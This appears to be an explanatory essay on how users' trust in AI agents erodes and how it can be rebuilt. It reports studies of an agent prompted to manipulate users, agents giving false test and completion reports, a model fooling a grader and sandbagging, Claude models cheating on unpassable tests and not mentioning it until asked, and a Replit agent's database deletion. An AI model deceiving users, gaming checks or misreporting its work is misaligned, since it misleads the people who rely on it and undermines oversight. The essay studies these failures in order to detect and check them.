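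Participants first rated the truth of eight statements from 0 to 100, then chose a topic from those they rated low and felt unsure about. Each then sent the agent seven to ten messages. For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM began tagging replies that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, after the agent's third reply. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the wording highlighted and the hidden incentive named. The other 250 used an ordinary chat window. DISARM identified the tactics from the plan that the agent wrote before each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify them from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges.

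The interface had its intended effect. People without it moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points.

At the end, the researchers told everyone that they had prompted the agent to manipulate, and what it had been after. Participants had rated four statements about AI assistants in general, on a seven-point scale, before the conversation. They now rated them again, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude named as examples:

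| Belief about AI assistants in general | Ordinary chat (250 people) | DISARM (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

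Every drop is statistically significant except the one in "best interests" among people who had the ordinary chat. "Best interests" was also the only belief that dropped significantly further with DISARM.

Smith and colleagues conclude that meeting a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI generally, whether or not people saw the tags. The experiment can't quite establish this because nobody in it talked to an honest agent. Ratings might also have fallen after half an hour of questions about bias and hidden motives, or after any debriefing that revealed a deception. The extra fall in "best interests" ratings among people who saw the tags is firmer evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to see them. Both groups knew the agent's aim by the time they answered, so seeing the tactics labelled one by one must have had an effect that a plain statement at the end did not. Perhaps it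 made the agent's motives harder to forget.

These falls don't seem to be an overcorrection. The largest is about 0.6 points, and participants had some reason for them. They had learned that whoever sets up a chatbot can tell it to manipulate users, and that users without help may not notice. The ordinary-chat group, for example, had rated the agent's intentions at 5.02 out of 7 before the debriefing. But this is little evidence of what the makers of ChatGPT or Claude have told their assistants to do. It seems fair to be a bit slower to act without double-checking, but not to treat every assistant as a manipulator.

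Before the debriefing, people with DISARM rated the agent as much less ethical than the others did (2.81 against 4.59, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations). The gap in how far they planned to act on its advice was smaller (3.23 against 4.24, or 0.52 standard deviations), and about the same size as the gap in how capable they thought the agent was. The wording of the question may partly explain the smaller gap, because people rated whether they would act on "at least some" of the advice, and biased advice can still contain something useful. The question also measured only what people intended to do with this agent, not what they did with it or with other assistants. People who saw the tags requested sources or other support for a claim in only 21 of their 1,927 messages (1.1%), although a manipulative agent's own sources would have been a weak check.

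### From one algorithm to the next

The DISARM experiment can't show whether people generalise more from a bad machine than from a bad person. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same kind of calculation wrong in Kentucky.

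The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found a similar gap in a nationally representative sample and another among people who worked or had trained in technology. They attribute the gap to a perception that algorithms are more alike than people are. In a further study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this work at 5.60 and that of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference.

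The result that matters most for users of agents comes from a study in which some participants also read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who did not read this, and their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating of a person (4.45). People did respond to information about where a system came from, although the text partly gave them the conclusion by adding that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group.

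Ratings also dropped, from 5.39 to 4.30, when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. This can be explained without a theory about groups, since a person might catch the algorithm's mistakes.

The main studies compare an algorithm's failure with a person's, and none includes a control group that read about no failure. Part of the half-point gap could therefore come from an existing belief that algorithms are bad at this work. Longoni and colleagues reasonably respond that a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after the news about contractors.

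In another study, an algorithm's failure carried over to other algorithms (5.14) more than a brand's failure carried over to other brands (4.21). Participants blamed people for the brand's error but blamed the algorithm itself for its own. A company that attributes a false report to "hallucinations" may therefore shift some of the damage to its competitors.

Later work limits the claim that people are harsher on machines. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes two studies of reactions to an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first (720 people), this lowered people's moral opinion of the assistant's whole group about equally for chatbot and human assistants. In the second (684 people), where the assistant had a name and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general", the bad opinion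 spread only to AIs.

Manoli and colleagues may have reached a different result from Longoni and colleagues because they studied a different kind of failure. Sabotage is an integrity violation, while a wrong benefits calculation looks like a mistake. Manoli and colleagues also measured how moral people thought the group was and how much moral concern it deserved, not how accurate it would be. Both studies used short written scenarios, so neither shows whether one AI system's failure leads people to stop using another.

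### Leaving an algorithm that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recorded choices with money at stake, though these concerned the algorithm that had made the errors, not a different one. In the first study, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus.

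The model outperformed the participants in all five studies, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a human forecaster. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38.

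It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, since its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which may well have been worse than they expected. But they were mistaken to switch to a forecaster that was off by about 27. A developer who drops an agent over a false report likewise needs to know whether the replacement's reports are any better.

A user who distrusts only one AI product can try another, but someone who distrusts all AI can rely only on her own work or a colleague's. Participants in the experiments could choose only between the algorithm and a human forecaster, so the results don't show whether they would have accepted a different algorithm.

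Algorithm aversion has not held up as a general rule. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe the evidence that people mistrust algorithms as mixed, though the supporting results they list include people relying on humans after seeing an algorithm err. A review summarised by The Living Library lists five causes of algorithm aversion, one of which is that people react more harshly to an algorithm's errors than to a human's. Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Berger and others in which reliance on an algorithm that could learn did not drop more than reliance on a person. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

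Both remedies could mislead users. They may wrongly think an agent remembers their corrections, or feel better about it after editing its instructions even if its reports don't become more accurate.

Distrust can also spread too far within one product. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces an abstract describing laboratory experiments in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They then drew overly strong conclusions from failures on tasks that people find easy. A false test report is such a failure, because anyone can check which test files ran. The developer may conclude that the agent can't write decent tax code either, although the false report is only weak evidence of that.

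### When the second tool deserves a check

Suppose the developer also uses a second coding agent, made by another company. She thinks 2% of its test reports are false if the fault was specific to the first product, and 15% if both products share the cause. If s is the chance of a shared cause, her estimate for the second tool is

p = s × 15% + (1 − s) × 2%.

As before, rerunning the tests takes 5 minutes, a missed failure wastes 120, and checking pays above 4.2%:

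| Chance of a shared cause | Estimated share of false reports | Average loss per unchecked report | Does a 5-minute check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 4.0 min | No |
| 1 in 6 | 4.2% | 5.0 min | Break-even |
| 30% | 5.9% | 7.1 min | Yes |

At 30%, she should check a tool that she has never caught in a falsehood. At 10%, checking every report would be an overcorrection, though it would take her only about a minute per report.

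She would lose less time by finding out the cause than by following either policy without knowing it. If she knew the cause, she would check only when it was shared, and would otherwise accept an average loss of 2.4 minutes per report. If the probability that the cause is shared is 30%, her expected loss falls from 5 minutes per report to about 3.2, which saves roughly three hours over 100 reports. If it is 10%, she saves a little over two hours. In both cases, an hour spent looking into the cause saves more time than it takes.

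She can also learn from the second tool's record. If she starts from a 30% chance of a shared cause, checking six reports and finding them all true brings her estimate just below the threshold, and she can stop checking. One false report has a much larger effect, because it is 7.5 times as likely under a shared cause. For the developer who started from a 10% chance and rightly left the second tool alone, it would raise that chance to about 45% and the estimate to 7.9%, so she should start checking too.

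All of this depends on the 2%, which needs evidence. If she knows only that nothing has visibly gone wrong with the second tool, she knows no more about it than she knew about the first one before the eleven tests failed.

### Model, connector or vendor

Two AI products can share the source of a false report in at least three ways. The most obvious is a shared underlying model, since many AI products run on models from the same few companies. They can also share a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside tool such as a test runner or a mailbox. Or they can share a vendor, the company that sells the product, writes the agent's standing instructions and decides which documents it can consult.

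| What the products share | What could go wrong in both | How a user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A tendency to report unfinished work as done | Look for the model's name in the settings or documentation; if the product allows it, repeat the task with another model |
| Connector | Cut-off or missing output, which any agent would misreport | Compare what the test runner printed with what the agent received, if the log shows both |
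| Vendor | Instructions that favour short, confident reports; gaps in documentation | Check who makes each product; ask both agents about a feature that the user can test |

A fault in a shared connector is the easiest of these to confirm. If the connector passes on the results of only the first test file, a developer can see that in the log. She should then doubt test reports from every agent that uses the connector, whatever model the agent runs on, but this fault gives her no reason to doubt their reports about renamed files. Replit's agent lacked access to the company's documentation on backups, which is a vendor fault. Another agent on the same platform could have made the same false claim about rollback, while an agent on another platform might have had access to the right documentation.

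If two products use the same model, a misdescription by one is more likely to have a cause that also affects the other. But the products can give the model different instructions and tools, so one may disclose its limitations while the other hides them.

Learning that the systems came from different contractors reassured people in the study by Longoni and colleagues, but it would be a poor guide here because two contractors can build on the same model and connector. A user who relied on brand names would check too little.

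Two products with none of the three in common could still share a cause. Smyth and colleagues found undisclosed gaps in file reviews from a pool of twelve models. Pooling could hide large differences between models, but the result makes a fault unique to one product a less likely explanation for that kind of claim.

Users can also be wrong to distrust a system because it shares a model with a harmful agent. The agent in the DISARM experiment ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its harmful aim came from the researchers' instructions, so a participant who gave up Gemini products because of it would have been avoiding the wrong thing.

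## Evidence in place of assurances: checking tools and agents' own admissions

A developer who has caught an agent in one false test report gains little from another statement by that agent, whether an apology, a promise or a new report. After the database deletion, Replit kept its agent away from live data, which limits the harm but doesn't make its reports more reliable. Many users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues started checking by hand, which takes time. Newer tools try to reduce that work by requiring proof from the agent or comparing its reports with its log. OpenAI has also trained a model to report its own failures.

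### Proof before the next step

Many developers keep a rules file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The rules tend to lose influence as the session goes on, and developers can't easily tell whether the agent followed them. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that makes the agent show that it followed the rules.

Zoro runs alongside a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. When the agent writes a plan, a language model attaches the relevant rules to each step, and the developer decides how strictly each one applies. A "non-strict" rule is only a reminder. A "strict" rule requires evidence, such as the lines of code that satisfy it, and a "testable" rule also requires a unit test. If the agent tries to finish a step without the required evidence, a command-line program rejects the attempt and lists the rules that still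 need it. In one worked example, the agent adds a field to a database and tries to move on. After the program rejects the attempt, the agent has to update the existing records, test the update and submit the test. The developer can read all of this in a panel beside the plan.

Ma and colleagues first tested Zoro without users, on nine programming tasks. Each set-up ran once per task:

| Set-up | Rules followed | Features completed |
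|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 51% | 64% |
| Rules file, and the agent marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules written into the plan, no proof required | 68% | 61% |
| Rules written into the plan, proof required | 80% | 77% |

The differences in completed features were not statistically significant. The gain in rule-following was largest for "process rules", which govern what the agent does while it works, such as asking before a destructive action. The agent followed 35% of these with a rules file alone and 87% with the full system. "Run the whole test suite before reporting" is a process rule, so the developer in the tax example could expect a large benefit.

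The agent whose word is in doubt still supplies the evidence, because it picks the code to show and writes the test. Ma and colleagues warn that this evidence doesn't guarantee that the agent followed a rule, and that trusting it too much can give developers false confidence. Even in the full system, the agent broke one rule in five, often by following a vague rule too literally. But bad evidence is easier to expose than a false statement, because a developer can open the code or run the test.

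### Twelve developers who supervised less

Ma and colleagues then watched 12 experienced developers do two tasks each with Zoro and Codex, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. Nine initially doubted that an agent would follow their rules but became more confident as they used the tool. One, a doctoral student, normally breaks his work into stages and checks each one because he doesn't trust an agent to respect his constraints throughout. This time he wrote the constraints as rules and let Zoro enforce them. Another said that with proof of this kind, "you don't have to look inside the codebase".

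Participants also began to ask for less proof. They enforced 77 rules in the first task and carried 56 of them over to the second. One participant stopped enforcing a rule about where icons come from because the agent had followed it once. Another said she would stop enforcing a rule after seeing it pass, as long as she could still look up when the agent had used it.

The test without users gives a rough idea of whether this was warranted. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check one rule by hand. The earlier formula for when a check pays then gives these thresholds:

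| Set-up | Chance that the agent broke a rule | Checking pays if a broken rule costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 49% | 10 min |
| Rules in the plan, no proof | 32% | 16 min |
| Rules in the plan, proof required | 20% | 25 min |

Checking somewhat less was therefore justified, and the doctoral student was probably right to hand over his routine checks. Never looking at the code would be a mistake for any rule whose violation could waste more than 25 minutes, such as one about migrating customer records. Dropping the proof for the icon rule raised the chance of a violation, but a wrong icon takes only a minute to replace.

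Users would be relapsing into unchecked trust if they also stopped checking rules whose violation does serious harm. One pass is weak evidence, since a user who starts from even odds and sees the agent follow a rule once should still put the chance of a violation next time at one in three. A developer who used to accept "All tests pass" without checking could also come to accept a panel full of proofs without opening any, and she would still be relying on the agent's word in a more convincing format.

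Participants' confidence tracked a real improvement. The agent applied 78% of the enforced rules correctly in the first task and 94% in the second, after participants had rewritten the rules it had misapplied. To judge whether participants relaxed enforcement too much, researchers would need to know whether the agent kept following the rules they had stopped enforcing. The study also isn't a direct test of trust repair, because the sceptics' doubts came from earlier work with agents rather than from catching this one in a falsehood.

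### Comparing a report with the log

Besides measuring how common unfaithful work reports are, Yang and colleagues studied what makes them wrong and built a tool to catch them. They started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded it. They compared each disputed claim with the commands, outputs and files in the log, and asked whether the log contradicted it or simply didn't support it. They were able to classify 339 claims into 11 subtypes, which they grouped into four categories:

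| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent predicted that a plugin would start normally after a test with a stand-in for the real services. It hung on the user's next try. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-dos when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause. |
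| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the previous version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In many of these cases the agent had done real work and run real checks, but the checks didn't establish what it claimed. So a developer who sees a passing test still needs to find out what it tested.

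A correct result doesn't guarantee an accurate account, either. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents delivered 122 correct verdicts, but 16 of the responses misreported facts. A developer who checked only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

False claims also take time to sort out after users discover them. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, this took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity, with a median of 5.57 minutes. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, although the broken software may account for some of that.

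The tool, FaithDetector, gives a language model (GPT-6 Astra) the report, the log up to that point and a set of checks based on the four categories. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Yang and colleagues compared it with a plain request to the same model to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled:

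| Measure | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |
| Claims without an alarm that were unfaithful | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Macro-F1, the paper's overall score | 80.4% | 93.1% |

The third row is the most useful to a developer deciding whether to accept a claim. These rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful to begin with. The developer in the tax example had a threshold of 4.2%. If test reports were like the other claims in the study, she should still rerun the tests after a plain request found nothing, but she could accept a report that FaithDetector had passed.

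The margin is thin, and detection would probably be harder in real use. The evaluation left out claims that the logs couldn't settle, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels and the detector may share errors. All the sessions come from public projects. The researchers present the tool as support for a reviewer and have not tested how its alarms affect users' decisions.

### What the agent's own log can't establish

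A detector of this kind depends on the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers cases where an agent and the team running it write their own records and may leave actions out. Those records can be enough to refute a claim, but to support one, an auditor needs evidence that no violation went unrecorded. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that a log can be intact but incomplete.

Independent records matter most for claims that something did not happen. If an agent reports that it never touched the live database, its own log can show that the claim is false but can't prove it true. The database server's log could prove it if another party runs the server and every change passes through it. "I ran all thirty test files" is easier to confirm, because the test runner's output shows which files ran.

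*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) says that work should be marked complete only on independently observed evidence, never on the agent's own report. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44%.

### Training a model to admit failures

Rules and detectors check the agent from outside. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change what the model reports. After giving its answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking produced a second output, a "confession", that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

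A confession differs from an ordinary report in how it is rewarded. In training, the main answer earned a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score never affected the answer's reward. A model that cheated on a task and admitted it could therefore keep the reward for the task and earn another for the admission.

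In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the program grading the answer. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. When OpenAI deliberately trained the model against this weak grader, the answers became better at fooling it, while the confessions became more accurate.

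In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model to confess honestly even after cheating on a task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if the model can show how it cheated, and the grader accepts that account more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one, even if a false one would also trick the grader half the time.

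The argument is strongest when the model has something specific to admit. A confession that reports no problems is as hard to check as the work itself, so a model could learn to give one whenever the grader was unlikely to find the fault. Such a confession gives the user only another claim that the work was done.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it failed. If it failed in half of all cases, it confessed to about 91% of its failures, but if it failed in a tenth of them, it confessed to only 56%. A developer needs to know roughly how often the model failed to judge how far to trust a confession that reports no failures.

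A model can also admit only the failures it has recognised. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Similarly, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training models to admit factual errors made them more honest in other situations mainly when the admissions matched what the models treated as true, even if that was wrong. An agent that mistakes cut-off test output for a complete run would not know there was an error to admit.

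### What has followed in 2026

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made the model much more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure, except in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a rule against releasing models that scored too well. It therefore seems harder to get a model to admit why it misbehaved than to admit what it did.

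OpenAI's researchers also said they wanted to test confessions at a larger scale, across the environments they use to train their products. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the company's documentation for that model still advises users to supervise its work as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks.

Training a model to confess changes the same model that does the work, so it could in theory make the work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses this possible side effect by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays off while the model is working.

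Models also make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of the traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific, incriminating confession from a model that had no planted flaw. An agent can therefore invent a detailed admission, or exaggerate one, as the Replit agent did with "months of work."

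In ordinary work reports, agents' admissions of failure or partial completion may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. None of the 21 admissions conflicted with the records. All nine reports that the records did not support claimed completion. With only 21 admissions, the true error rate for admissions could still be over 10%.

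Agents without confession training may also admit more when asked. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. The models cheated 55 times by writing code to fit the particular test. Sonnet and Opus accounted for 52 of these cheats and mentioned none of them until Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know. After that request, the models disclosed all 55.

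Ghosh's study has a single author, who also made its logging tool, and covers only one company's models. Even so, asking the agent takes almost no effort. The wording probably matters. In the session logs described earlier, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked and got another false completion report. Asking "Is there anything I should know about how you made the tests pass?" at least invites an admission.

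### How users respond to admissions

A search found no experiments on how users respond to trained admissions. OpenAI's tests measure the model's accuracy, and Mittal and colleagues surveyed people about what they would do after various failures, but not after an agent had admitted one.

People might penalise agents for being honest, as they seem to have done when the robot that lied about the police admitted its deception. A company that chose its agent's behaviour based on user ratings could therefore end up removing such admissions.

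Lower trust in that piece of work would be appropriate. Researchers could more usefully test whether users then draw the right conclusion from a report with no admission. They could give developers a series of reports from an agent whose rate of missed admissions they had measured, and record when the developers rerun the tests.

### What the user still takes on faith, and what it costs

| Approach | What the user still has to believe | Cost |
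|---|---|---|
| Zoro | The agent's chosen code and tests really show that it followed the rule | About four times as many tokens, plus time to read the proof; five of the 12 participants reported a heavier mental load |
| FaithDetector | The log is complete and the detector has read it correctly | A second model's work, plus roughly one alarm per report to look into |
| Trained admissions | The model registered its failure and reported it | One more message to read |

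The tax example shows how these differences play out. Suppose the developer receives 100 test reports and ten are false, with the same 5-minute reruns and 120-minute losses as before:

| What she does | Time spent checking | Time lost to missed reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every report | 0 | 1,200 min | 1,200 min |
| Reruns the tests after every report | 500 min | 0 | 500 min |
| Reruns them only after a FaithDetector alarm | 54 min | 156 min | 210 min |
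| Reruns them only after an admission, if the agent admits 91% of false reports | 46 min | 108 min | 154 min |
| Reruns them only after an admission, if the agent admits 56% | 28 min | 528 min | 556 min |
| Reads the test runner's full output with each report, for 30 seconds | 50 min | 0 | 50 min |

The FaithDetector row assumes that the tool does as well on test reports as on other claims. The admission rows assume that the agent never confesses to something it didn't do. If it falsely confessed for 20% of the true reports, she would rerun the tests 18 more times, which would add 90 minutes.

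Reading the output takes the least effort because it shows directly whether the agent's claim is true. Zoro's strictest setting comes close to this if the proof is the test runner's own output and not the agent's summary of it. Such output is harder to get for claims like "the page works on a phone", for which some of Zoro's participants thought code excerpts and unit tests were not enough.

Relying on the agent's admissions is better than rerunning the tests every time only if the agent admits more than about 61% of its false reports. The developer could estimate that share by rerunning the tests and counting the admissions, but if one report in ten is false, she would need to rerun the tests for about 200 reports, which would take more than 16 hours, to find 20 false ones. The agent's maker could measure the share far more easily and publish the result.
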